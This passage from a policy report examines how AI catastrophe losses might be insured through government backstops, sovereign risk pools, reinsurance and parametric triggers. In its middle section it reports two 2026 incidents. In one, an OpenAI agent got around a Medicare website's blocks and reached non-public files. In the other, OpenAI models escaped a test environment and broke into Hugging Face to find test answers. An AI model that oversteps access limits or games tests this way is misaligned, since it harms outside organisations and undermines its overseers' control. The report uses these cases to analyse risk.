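When private insurers have refused to cover rare and enormous losses, governments have sometimes stepped in. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957, with the Price-Anderson Act, and for terrorism in 2002. Britain set up a terrorism scheme, Pool Re, in 1993. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI, with the nuclear law as the main model.

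Such a backstop would have three layers. Each AI company would first buy private insurance. If claims exceeded that cover, a fund financed by the whole industry would pay, with part of the money collected after the accident. The government would pay only when both were exhausted. Trout and colleagues suggest roughly $500 million for the private layer and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

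Suppose the industry fund is $20 billion and a faulty model causes $30 billion of valid claims. Private insurance pays $0.5 billion, the industry fund pays $20 billion and the government pays the remaining $9.5 billion. The other AI companies pay before taxpayers do, which gives them a reason to care about each other's safety.

The law would also have to define the event that triggers the scheme. CSIS wants it to specify the kind of model failure, a minimum total loss and an official who certifies that the conditions are met. Otherwise victims could wait years while lawyers argue about whether the scheme applies.

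A backstop could also keep insurance available after the first disaster. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. Their example is the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when a lack of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. This is a worst-case estimate, but a government might pay for a backstop to avoid such wider losses even if AI companies could afford the direct damage.

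No country has yet built a national backstop for AI losses. In the United States it remains a proposal, and CSIS itself wants Congress to collect data on AI losses before committing money. American lawmakers have moved faster on safety rules than on compensation. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, although a revised product liability law covers software. In March 2026, Chinese ministries called for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI. The system is meant to speed up adoption, and one early Chinese product covers harm to copyright and reputation rather than catastrophic losses.

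Existing terrorism schemes might pay in a few cases. The American programme can cover a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism, and Britain's Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018. Pool Re could therefore pay if a terrorist used AI to wreck a British factory. Neither scheme would cover an accidental failure or an AI agent acting without instructions, because these would not be terrorism.

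### Why a foreign victim might get nothing

A national backstop protects only those its law specifies, and the government that pays for it will naturally put its own voters first. CSIS argues for a backstop almost entirely in terms of American businesses, American insurers and competition with China, and does not consider the interests of foreign victims.

If a fault in an American company's model stopped card payments in the United States and Jamaica for a week, a US government backstop modelled on the American terrorism insurance programme would reimburse participating insurers for part of what they paid their customers. A shop in Ohio might benefit through its insurer, but a shop in Kingston insured by a Jamaican company outside the scheme would get nothing from it.

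If the backstop works like the nuclear law, it pays claims for which the AI company is legally liable. The Jamaican shop would have a better chance of being paid, provided the law covered losses abroad. It would still have to show, possibly in an American court, that the AI company owed it compensation, and doing so might cost more than a week's sales. If total claims exceeded the fund, Congress would have to decide whether to treat foreign claimants the same as Americans.

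Jamaica could not easily copy the American scheme. It has no large AI developers to pay into an industry fund, and a foreign company might stop selling there rather than pay a heavy charge to serve a small market. Jamaican taxpayers would therefore have to fund the whole backstop, in a country where one hurricane did damage worth 41 per cent of GDP.

### Two breaches in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how a cross-border AI accident might unfold. Neither was a catastrophe, and neither is known to have injured anyone.

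On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. It reached some non-public statistics and internal files, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

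The government took much longer to find out than the agent took to break in:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent entered the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Australian officials noticed the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach |
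| 24 September | Australia made it public |

These dates come mainly from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". The government was unaware of the breach for 84 days. By contrast, the Caribbean pool pays within 14 days of a storm, partly because a hurricane is immediately apparent.

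OpenAI executive Jason Kwon later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given notice much sooner, and accepted that Australia might never have found the breach on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports a public apology but mentions no payment. Australia still had to pay for its response, in which it set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and ordered a review of government computer systems. A rich country can afford that without help, but a small island might have to hire foreign specialists at short notice.

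In the other incident, in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safety restrictions to measure their hacking ability, and they apparently attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. According to CSIS, the models did not touch any customer data.

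Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it for complete records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. Researchers would use the computing power to build defences against similar attacks (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*), so the $100 million was not an estimate of the company's own losses. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*), and CSIS later found no change.

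Both companies are based in the United States, so the Hugging Face breach provides little evidence about cross-border risk. The Australian case is better evidence, because an American company's test led to an intrusion into a foreign government's website. It was probably not unique, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents. These incidents show that AI systems can do unauthorised things abroad, but an insurer can't work out from them how often such an intrusion would cause serious damage, or how large the damage would be.

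In both cases, any compensation depended on a lawsuit or on OpenAI's goodwill. That is tolerable when the damage is small, but after a disaster a government could not wait for either before paying for emergency services.

### Four kinds of loss

A serious AI accident could cause several kinds of loss at once, and a sovereign pool would suit some much better than others.

| Loss | Example | Who might pay without a pool | What a pool could do |
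| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A government's emergency costs | Paying benefits by hand while computers are down | The treasury, lenders and donors | Pay the government directly |
| Private economic loss | A factory stops or a bank loses money | The owner, its insurers or a liable AI company | Help only if the government passes money on |
| Injury and death | Patients suffer when hospital systems fail | Health services, liability insurers or a liable company | Help to fund emergency care, but not compensate victims |
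| Slow or diffuse harm | Gradual job losses or widespread misinformation | Welfare systems and, in some cases, a liable company | Very little |

Emergency costs suit the existing pools best, because those pools were built to give governments quick cash. Suppose an AI-assisted attack disables a small country's welfare system for three weeks, and the government must deliver benefits to 200,000 households by hand. The benefits are already in the budget, but delivery costs an extra $5 per household per week, or $3 million in total. The government also needs engineers and new equipment. If the attack has also stopped the customs service from collecting duties, the treasury may be short of cash for the benefits too. A $10 million payout would help the government considerably, even if the attack cost the whole economy $500 million.

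Private losses are usually too large for a pool to cover. After a destructive cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion, more than all the cover the Caribbean pool sold to its members in 2024/25. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded, and the case lasted until January 2024. An AI attack linked to a foreign state could lead to the same dispute. A government might use part of a pool payout to keep essential firms open, but the payout could not replace business insurance.

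Compensating people for injury and death requires a different kind of scheme from a sovereign risk pool, which sends one payment to a finance ministry. Someone has to decide who was hurt, whether the AI system caused it and how much each family should receive, and the pool does none of this. The treaty funds for nuclear and oil-spill damage are closer to what victims need. In the meantime, general and product liability policies may help because they still often cover physical injuries caused by faulty AI, but the victim may first have to prove fault. British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person in Britain would usually have to show that someone was negligent, and courts have not yet settled how careful an AI company must be.

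Governments can deal with slow harm through taxes, regulation and welfare payments, without the quick cash that a pool provides. Much of the existing evidence about AI harm is of little use for pricing a catastrophe. RAND found that misinformation dominated recorded AI incidents and intellectual property dominated the lawsuits, and a pool would learn little from either about the chance that AI will shut down a power grid.

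### Losses too large for any insurance

Insurance moves money from people who escaped a disaster to those it harmed. A Caribbean government can use a payout to buy food and tarpaulins because factories and farms elsewhere are still working. If an AI catastrophe damaged most of the world's economy at once, money would buy much less. The pool's investments might also have lost their value, and its reinsurers might have failed.

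Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but no premium could buy protection against the existential ones. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay claims or receive the money, so the only useful spending on extinction risk is on prevention.

Insurance prices would not fully reflect the risk of human extinction. An insurer with $10 billion of capital would lose all of it, and no more, whether an accident caused $50 billion of claims or killed everyone, so it has no financial reason to charge more for the possibility of extinction. A low premium for AI catastrophe cover would therefore not be evidence that extinction is unlikely.

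## Does pooling still help when one AI failure can strike every member?

Pooling saves capital because the members' worst years rarely coincide. An AI failure that reached every member at once could wipe out this saving.

Suppose that a pool has n members of equal size. Each member's yearly loss has a variance of σ², which measures how widely the loss swings around its average. The correlation between any two members' losses is ρ, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average loss per member then has this variance:

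variance = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If ρ is 0, pooling ten members cuts the variance to a tenth of what one member would face alone. The benefit shrinks as ρ rises, and when ρ is 1, pooling doesn't reduce the variance at all. For values in between, the first few new members lower the variance, but it never falls below ρσ², however many countries join.

The next table gives the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, as a share of a single member's.

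| Correlation | 10 members | 100 members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Growing from 10 members to 100 makes a pool far more stable if members' losses are unrelated, but it adds very little stability if those losses have a correlation of only 0.2. An AI pool with correlated losses therefore couldn't make itself much more stable by recruiting more countries of the same kind.

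### Ten states that each risk $1 billion

Insurers hold capital for severe years, so it helps to look at those years directly. Imagine ten states that each face a 5 per cent chance per year of losing $1 billion. Without a pool, each state needs $1 billion to be sure of covering its loss, or $10 billion between them. If their losses are independent, the chances for the whole group are:

| States with a loss in the year | Chance |
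| --- | --- |
| None | 59.9% |
| One | 31.5% |
| Two | 7.5% |
| Three | 1.0% |
| Four or more | 0.1% |

A pool with $2 billion would run out slightly more often than once in 100 years, while one with $3 billion would run out only about once in 1,000 years. The pool therefore needs $3 billion to cover 1-in-100-year losses, and the ten states save $7 billion of capital by joining it.

Now suppose that each state's 5 per cent annual chance of a loss consists of a 2 per cent chance from a common shock, such as the failure of an AI model that all ten use, and a 3 per cent chance from local accidents. The group's average loss is still $500 million a year, but in one year out of 50, all ten states lose $1 billion each. The 1-in-100-year total is back at $10 billion, so the pool saves nothing at that standard.

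A pool can fail completely to diversify losses in the worst years even when the correlation between members' losses is moderate. In this example the correlation is only about 0.39. The formula gives a standard deviation for the average loss that is a third smaller than a single state's, which makes the pool look useful despite that failure.

A pool with a lower standard would still save money. If the ten states wanted enough capital to cover losses in all but one year in 40, they would need $2 billion, because the common shock is rarer than that. The pool would pay for nearly all local accidents in full. In a common shock, it would have 20 cents for each dollar of loss and would have to divide the money among members, as the Caribbean pool (CCRIF) plans to do if its own funds run short. Members might accept this if they knew about it in advance.

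### What storm pools gain from distant members

For storms, there is good evidence on how much a wider pool could save. In *Increasing countries’ financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling*, Ciullo, Strobl and colleagues (2023) estimated how well CCRIF and the Pacific pool spread their cyclone risk and which countries they would need to add to spread it better.

Historical records are too short to show what a 1-in-200-year loss looks like. The researchers therefore used more than 90,000 simulated storms, based on the climate from 1979 to 2019, to build 10,000 artificial years. They then modelled each country's losses from wind, using population and night-time lights to estimate where the valuable property was.

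They measured diversification in three steps:

1. Calculate each country's average loss in its own worst years, meaning those at least as bad as its 1-in-200-year loss, and add up the results.
2. Calculate the pool's average total loss in the pool's worst years.
3. Divide the pool's figure by the countries' combined figure, and subtract the result from 1.

A score of 0 means that the members' worst years coincide completely, which Ciullo and colleagues say makes pooling "useless". A score of 0.5 means that the pool's worst years cost half as much as the members' separate worst years combined. The ten imaginary states would score about 0.69 with independent losses and 0 with the common shock.

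A computer search then looked for the combination of countries with the highest score. The results for the existing pools were:

| Pool | Current score | Best extension within the region | Best worldwide extension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCRIF | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Pacific pool | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

CCRIF scores poorly now because Jamaica dominates its cyclone risk. In the pool's worst years, Jamaica's average loss is 94 per cent of what it suffers in its own worst years, so a terrible year for the pool is usually terrible for Jamaica too. Papua New Guinea has a similar position in the Pacific. Adding neighbours does not always help. Saint Martin and Sint Maarten, which share an island, had a correlation of 0.95, and the search left both out of the best pool for their region. The worldwide version of CCRIF instead included countries such as Vietnam, Malaysia and Bangladesh, whose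 cyclones are largely unrelated to Jamaica's.

The study covers only cyclones, while CCRIF also insures earthquakes and heavy rain. It does not calculate how much premiums would fall. Some countries, including Jamaica and Vietnam, appeared in the best version of more than one regional pool but could join only one. Reinsurers already combine Caribbean hurricanes with Asian typhoons in their own accounts, so the pools may already get part of the benefit through reinsurance prices.

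The same pattern appears with drought. In *Global risk pooling mitigates financial risk from drought in hydropower-dependent countries*, Cuppari, Pavelsky and Characklis (2026) designed policies for 15 countries, from Norway to Zambia, that would pay when dry weather cut their electricity output. To cover a 1-in-200-year loss, the countries would need about $4 billion in reserves if each held its own, but $2.7 billion if they pooled the risk.

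Pooling cut the insurer's markup over the average payout by 94 per cent for Latvia, whose bad years rarely matched the other countries', but by only 8 per cent for Austria. Likewise, the most valuable new member of an AI pool would be a country whose banks and hospitals ran on different systems from everyone else's.

### A shared reinsurer for the four pools

The existing pools are trying to get some of these savings without merging. In 2023 they signed a memorandum that included exploring a joint reinsurance facility (Artemis). In April 2025 they received a joint grant of €4.7 million for shared projects and training (CCRIF, 2025).

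In February 2026, CCRIF, African Risk Capacity (ARC), the Pacific pool and the South-East Asian pool met for five days in Bellagio, Italy, and agreed to start designing a shared platform, according to *Four leading development risk pools consider joint reinsurance and risk finance platform* (Mixides, 2026). They will study whether they could combine capital, buy reinsurance together and share technical systems. Their current reinsurance contracts are usually short, and prices can change sharply. The Pacific pool hopes that joint buying will lower the cost and allow more countries to join.

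No such platform exists yet. The latest step came in November 2026 at COP31, the United Nations climate conference. The Global Shield against Climate Risks, an international disaster finance initiative, and its partners announced progress there towards a global reinsurance facility for the pools (Willard, 2026, *Proposal for global parametric risk pool reinsurance facility moves forward at COP31*). The facility was still a proposal, more than three years after the idea appeared in the memorandum.

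The platform would do less for AI than for weather. If the same faulty model could shut down ministries in Jamaica, Malawi and Fiji, joining their three regional pools would not spread that risk, because all three could face claims at once. An AI pool could still use the platform for accidents that affect one country at a time, and if the regional pools had already agreed on how to share capital, that would save the AI pool years.

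### How a few AI models could link the losses

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that reliance on a small number of foundation models is the main new problem AI creates for insurers. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They found no product that covers the losses that build up when one model's failure affects customers of many insurers.

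Insurance normally requires customers' losses to be mostly independent, but a single problem with an AI model can harm every business that relies on it. For example, a faulty update from the supplier might make the model give false answers to certain questions, hackers might find a weakness in the computers that run it, or a regulator might order its withdrawal. All the customers could then make claims at once.

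The independence condition fails most clearly. The total possible loss is also hard to limit because the number of customers keeps growing. Premiums high enough to cover the largest combined loss would be more than customers would pay. Leung and colleagues think some conditions still hold, though. The failures are unpredictable, and customers have little opportunity to cause them on purpose because they do not control the model.

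They then rank six ways of dealing with the problem by how soon they expect each to appear, not by how well it would work.

| Order | Arrangement | What it would improve | Main weakness or obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI companies promise to cover some of their customers' legal claims | Limits the cost of copyright and similar claims | Does not stop many customers from losing money at once |
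| 2 | Customers use more than one AI provider | Makes losses less closely linked | The second provider must really be able to take over |
| 3 | Customers own an insurer together | Members share small losses and reinsure large ones | Suits groups that use AI in similar ways |
| 4 | Insurers form a reinsurance pool | Spreads large losses across many insurers | Hard to define who should belong |
| 5 | Catastrophe bonds | Bring in money from investors | No accepted trigger |
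| 6 | A government backstop | Pays when private capital cannot | Little political support before a disaster |

A sovereign risk pool would most resemble a customer-owned insurer, with governments as the customers. Members with similar AI systems can agree on safety standards and compare their losses more easily, but they are more likely to suffer losses at the same time. A pool of very different countries would spread the risk better but be harder to run.

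Leung and colleagues explain well why losses might be correlated, but they don't estimate how correlated they are. They acknowledge that there is no public record of how often AI policies produce claims or how large those claims are. They say the problem would be smaller than they think if a major provider failed and many customers lost money without much disruption to the insurance market. In the meantime, they expect insurers to limit or exclude claims arising from a single provider's failure.

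### Countries do not all fail together

The extreme case, in which one model failure causes the same loss everywhere, is unlikely. Countries use different providers, and even customers of the same provider may run different versions of a model or use it for different tasks. An update that made a model's medical advice worse would harm a country that relied on it in hospitals much more than one that used it to draft letters. A government that had kept its paper procedures could also recover faster.

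The ten imaginary states show how much the choice of provider could matter. As before, each has a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, and two of those five percentage points come from the risk that its AI provider fails. Suppose each state depends on one provider and the providers fail independently.

| Number of providers | 1-in-100-year total | Saving compared with $10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
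| One, used by all ten states | $10 billion | None |
| Two, each used by five states | $5 billion | 50% |
| Five, each used by two states | $3 billion | 70% |

With five providers, the pool needs no more capital than it did when all losses were local. A rule that rewarded members for choosing different providers could therefore be worth billions of dollars. If every state divided its work between the same two providers, one provider's failure would reach all ten states, but it should do less damage in each.

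Assuming that providers fail independently is optimistic, because they may rent computers from the same cloud company or use the same open-source software. A criminal's method for manipulating one model may also work on others. Five companies may therefore represent only two or three independent risks, so a pool would have to investigate what its members' systems have in common.

Some AI incidents also don't involve a shared failure. In 2024 criminals stole $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong by imitating the finance chief's face and voice in a fake video conference. Leung and colleagues report that deepfake fraud has been the most frequent recent AI peril in public incident records. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare site likewise affected one government, although the same agent could presumably have done something similar elsewhere. Fraud is too small and too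 frequent for a catastrophe pool, but a larger local incident, such as an AI-assisted attack on one country's power grid, would suit it well.

A broader shock can also be very uneven. Lloyd's (2023), in *Lloyd’s systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn*, modelled a cyberattack on a major financial payments system. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, developed the scenario with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. It does not involve AI, but a faulty or hostile AI system could plausibly cause the same kind of disruption. The estimated losses over five years were:

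| Region | Loss ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| North America | 1,127.5 |
| Europe | 962.4 |
| Asia Pacific | 537.1 |
| Greater China | 509.7 |
| Latin America | 134.4 |
| Middle East | 119.3 |
| Africa | 41.6 |
| Caribbean | 10.8 |

Economic size explains much of the difference, but not all of it. Africa's economy is roughly a tenth the size of North America's, yet its loss is only about a twenty-seventh as large. Poorer countries may therefore be less exposed to some digital disasters, at least until they adopt the same systems as richer ones. But every region loses money in the same event, so members' claims still fall in the same year, even if some are smaller.

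A pool could separate the two kinds of risk and cover only local accidents. In the ten-state example, where each state has a 3 per cent chance of a local accident, this would take $2 billion of capital at the 1-in-100-year standard. Money for the common shock would then have to come from outside the group or from other years.

### Whether reinsurers could pay

Outside capital can help even when every member of a pool has a loss, provided that its suppliers do not lose their money in the same event. A reinsurer that covers Japanese earthquakes and Florida hurricanes can add AI risk to its portfolio. The diversification then comes from the reinsurer's other business, so the pool's members need not differ from one another.

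Capital dedicated to reinsurance reached a record $688 billion in mid-2026, according to Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026). Artemis' *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1’26 to record $147bn* (2026) reports that $541 billion of this was traditional reinsurers' capital and $147 billion was *alternative capital*, which investors supply through catastrophe bonds and similar arrangements. The broker Aon, which counts differently, put reinsurers' capital at $790 billion in March.

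Catastrophe bonds alone totaled almost $65.9 billion in June, up from $61.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to Artemis' *Total catastrophe bond issuance hits $16.1bn YTD in 2026* (2026). Nearly all of this capital already backs other commitments, and nobody could spend it all on one disaster.

The average loss in the Lloyd's scenario is $3.5 trillion, about five times Gallagher Re's figure for all reinsurance capital. Losses range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version, which Lloyd's describes as a 1-in-30-year event, to $16 trillion in the most severe, a 1-in-1,000-year event. These are losses of economic output, most of which is uninsured, so reinsurers would not have to pay the full $3.5 trillion. But reinsurance capital is too small to insure the world fully against a shock of this size.

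The sovereign pools have never tried to provide that much. CCRIF's payouts to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa covered about 1 per cent of the physical damage. If governments everywhere wanted cover on that scale for the Lloyd's scenario, they would need $35 billion:

| Comparison | Amount ($ billion) | $35 billion as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reinsurance capital, mid-2026 | 688 | 5% |
| Catastrophe bonds outstanding, June 2026 | 65.9 | 53% |
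| S&P's sample of reinsurers: budget for natural catastrophes in 2026 | 21 | 167% |

The last line, from S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*, shows how much a group of large reinsurers planned to pay for natural disasters in the year. The industry could pay out $35 billion, but doing so would severely damage it.

A pool for poorer regions would be much easier to finance. The losses for the Caribbean, Africa and Latin America come to about $187 billion, and 1 per cent of that is less than $1.9 billion. CCRIF already sells nearly that much cover, with a total of $1.8 billion for the current policy year (Willard, 2026, *CCRIF lifts parametric risk pool coverage another 14.5% to $1.8bn*). Reinsurers could afford to lose that much even if every member claimed on the same day.

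Reinsurers may still not want the pool's risk, or may charge a high price for it. A reinsurer might have to pay thousands of private customers after the same AI failure, including some whose policies never mentioned AI. Its investments could fall at the same time. It would also know less about the chance of a payout than it does for hurricanes. But capital is unusually plentiful at the moment. In mid-2026, buyers of American property catastrophe reinsurance obtained price cuts of 15 to 25 per cent, according to Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion* (2026). Reinsurers have enough money to cover a small pool, so its main difficulty is probably persuading them to take on this particular risk.

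### Spreading the cost over several years

When all the members lose money in the same year, none of them can help the others. But they can still spread the cost over their own good years by saving before the disaster or borrowing afterwards.

A joint reserve is the simplest way to do this. In the ten-state example, the common shock costs $10 billion once in 50 years on average, or $200 million a year. If the states saved that amount every year, without interest, they would need 50 years to build up $10 billion. The shock would have an 18 per cent chance of coming within the first ten years, when the reserve held at most $2 billion, and a 64 per cent chance of coming before the reserve was full.

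Large reserves are also expensive because the pool must be able to withdraw the money quickly, which usually means accepting a low return. In the study by Cuppari and colleagues, reserves of about $4 billion would cost the 15 countries roughly $224 million a year in lost investment income. At the same rate, a $10 billion reserve would cost the ten states about $560 million a year, which is more than their average losses from all causes.

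Borrowing solves the problem of an early disaster. If the ten states borrowed $10 billion after the shock at 4 per cent interest and repaid it over 20 years, they would pay about $736 million a year, or $74 million each. If the shock never came, they would pay only any fee for arranging the credit in advance. Joint borrowing could also lower the interest rate for weaker members if stronger members guaranteed the debt. European Union governments borrowed together during the COVID-19 pandemic, when all of them needed money at once.

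A loan suits a loss that is large but temporary. In the Lloyd's scenario, the worst damage comes in the first year and recovery is complete by the third. A government in that position needs cash to keep paying for hospitals and pensions, and can repay the loan once tax revenue recovers. If the disaster permanently destroyed part of the economy, the government might not have enough income to repay the debt.

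The members would have to agree on the loan before the disaster. Afterwards, ten damaged countries would be seeking loans at the same time, and the stronger members might refuse to guarantee the weaker ones' debts. A pool could combine the two methods by keeping a reserve of perhaps $2 billion for local accidents and arranging a credit line for the common shock. The reserve would pay out immediately while the members drew on the credit.

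Both methods need enough good years between the bad ones. Cuppari and colleagues warn that several droughts in a row could drain a pool's reserves faster than they had projected. Repeated AI failures could do the same if attackers reused a flaw before anyone repaired it, or if countries came to depend on AI faster than they learned to control it. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare site and Hugging Face within about a month of each other. Neither breach was expensive enough to test a reserve, but a pool that had to borrow after one disaster would find it much harder to borrow again a month later.

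## What measurable event could trigger an AI payout?

A pool with plenty of money can still fail if nobody agrees when it should pay. The Caribbean pool (CCRIF) avoids most disputes over payouts by relying on official storm data. Nobody publishes the equivalent for AI failures, so an AI pool would have to find something else to measure.

A good trigger must meet five conditions. Someone independent of the insured government and the AI company must measure it. The result must be available within days or, at worst, a few weeks. The trigger must closely track the government's losses, or basis risk will be high. Neither the government nor the AI company should be able to push the result across the threshold. Finally, insurers need enough data, or a good enough model, to set a price.

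Doing well on all five is hard because quick measurements tend to be only rough guides to the loss.

### Paying for a long outage

The closest existing product to parametric AI cover is a bond that pays out when cloud computing fails. Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet, so a long outage at one of them can stop thousands of businesses at once. Hannover Re, a German reinsurer, would then face claims from many insurers, and in 2024 it passed a small part of this risk to investors through a catastrophe bond called Cumulus Re. Artemis' *Hannover Re sponsors $13.75m Cumulus Re cloud outage catastrophe bond* describes it as the first catastrophe bond for cloud outages and the first cyber catastrophe bond with a parametric trigger.

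The bond would pay if a named cloud company failed to deliver certain services in certain US regions for longer than a set waiting period. The waiting period was 24 hours for the first two bonds, according to Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)*. Parametrix, which continuously monitors cloud services, measures the outage and calculates the payout. The trigger depends on how long the service is down, so nobody has to establish why it failed.

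Hannover Re has renewed the bond twice, for a year each time, raising the amount to $20 million in 2025 and $35 million in 2026. The latest version covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and includes European regions as well as American ones. Investors paid 93 cents for each dollar of the bond's face value. If no outage triggers it by April 2027, they will get the full dollar back, a return of about 7.5 per cent.

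Parametrix had plenty of data to model the risk. It has records of more than 2,600 past outages, according to Araullo's *Parametrix issues second cat bond to cover aggregated cloud-outage events*. An AI pool would start with much less data.

The bond did not pay in its first two years, although each of the three cloud companies had at least one significant outage in an important region in the second half of 2025, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). Amazon's outage on 20 October disrupted services "for hours" (SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief*), which was apparently too short to trigger a payout. That suits Hannover Re, which wants protection only against extreme losses. A government that could not process benefit claims for 15 hours might want a bond that covers shorter outages.

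A similar trigger would be easy to build for AI. An outside firm could send test questions to a foundation model every minute and record how long it fails to answer. But many dangerous AI failures are not outages. A model can keep answering every question while it recommends the wrong drug doses to hospitals or helps a criminal break into a ministry. A two-day outage, meanwhile, could do little harm if customers could switch to another model.

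The market is also still tiny. The $35 million bond is worth about 2 per cent of the cover that CCRIF sells. Of the 14 cyber catastrophe bonds that Artemis had listed by then, only the three Cumulus Re bonds were parametric.

### Estimating the whole economy's loss

Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) estimates how much a cyber incident cost the country. The insurer CFC and the law firm Weightmans set up this non-profit in 2023, and it began rating incidents publicly in 2025. Its technical committee, led by Ciaran Martin, a former head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre, gives each incident a category from one to five, as meteorologists do with hurricanes.

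The CMC considers an incident if it could cost more than £100 million, affects several organisations and has left enough data to assess, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*. The category depends on how many organisations lost at least £1,000 on their British operations and on their total loss, which includes lost business, repair work and ransom payments but not regulatory fines (IT Brew, 2025). An incident reaches Category 5 if it affects more than 136,000 organisations and costs more than £5 billion.

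Staff at the Cyber Monitoring Centre review the incident, then collect data, model the loss and propose a category. They aim to finish within 30 days of detecting the incident, but warned that it might take longer in 2025 (WiredGov's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched*).

| Incident | Date | Category | Estimated loss | Time until the rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software | July 2024 | 3 | At least £1 billion on the CMC's scale | Trial rating, made later |
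| Attacks on the retailers M&S and Co-op | April 2025 | 2 | £270 million to £440 million | About two months |
| Attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover | August 2025 | 3 | £1.9 billion | About eight weeks |

The CrowdStrike figure is inferred from the category and could be too high, because the rating also depends on the number of organisations affected. Computer Weekly reports the rating. The range for the retailers comes from the CMC's first live assessment, described in CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. For Jaguar Land Rover, Wells (2025) gives £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion.

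Both live ratings missed the 30-day target. The carmaker study took eight weeks, which is still fast for tracing losses through more than 5,000 organisations, many of them in the company's supply chain, but CCRIF would have paid about six weeks earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* praises the CMC's reports as transparent and impartial, and recommends them to American policymakers.

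An estimate like the CMC's tracks the loss much more closely than an outage does, though it measures the loss to the whole economy, not the government's own costs. It can also be disputed. If a policy paid for losses above £350 million, the insurer and the policyholder could each cite the estimate for the two retailers in their favour.

Each member of a pool would need its own thresholds for the scale, because a loss of £100 million is small for Britain but would have been more than a quarter of Grenada's GDP when Hurricane Ivan struck. Small states may lack the company data that the estimates require. The insurance industry set up the CMC, but a pool would need estimators who did not depend on the insurers that would have to pay.

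### Decisions by companies, courts and officials

A pool could instead pay when an AI company suspends a model or returns its customers to an earlier version. The news would usually be public within hours. But the company makes the decision, and a careful company might withdraw a model over a small fault while a careless one left a dangerous model running. A company that had to help fund each payout would also have a reason to delay withdrawing a model.

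Legal claims are harder to manipulate because courts test them. A policy might pay once AI companies owed victims more than $1 billion in total. But resolving claims can take years, as it did in Merck's dispute over the 2017 cyberattack.

An official declaration could be a much quicker trigger. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, already reserves its top category, "national cyber emergency", for attacks that cause sustained disruption to essential services or affect national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Europe's electricity network operators have developed a cross-border scale for cyberattacks, based on their potential impact, root cause, severity and gravity (ENTSO-E and DSO Entity's *Supporting document CACS methodology*).

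If a payout depended on an official declaration, governments hoping for money would lobby officials to make one, and the AI company's home government might lobby against it. An international authority would need fixed criteria and members who could resist lobbying from both sides. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because they would have to predict the officials' decision as well as the disaster.

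### Bonds issued by AI companies

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money and release it to pay for the damage if a disaster met the trigger. Developers with better safety ratings would pay investors a lower yearly return.

The article estimates the price by assuming that investors expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and want four to six times that on top:

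yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

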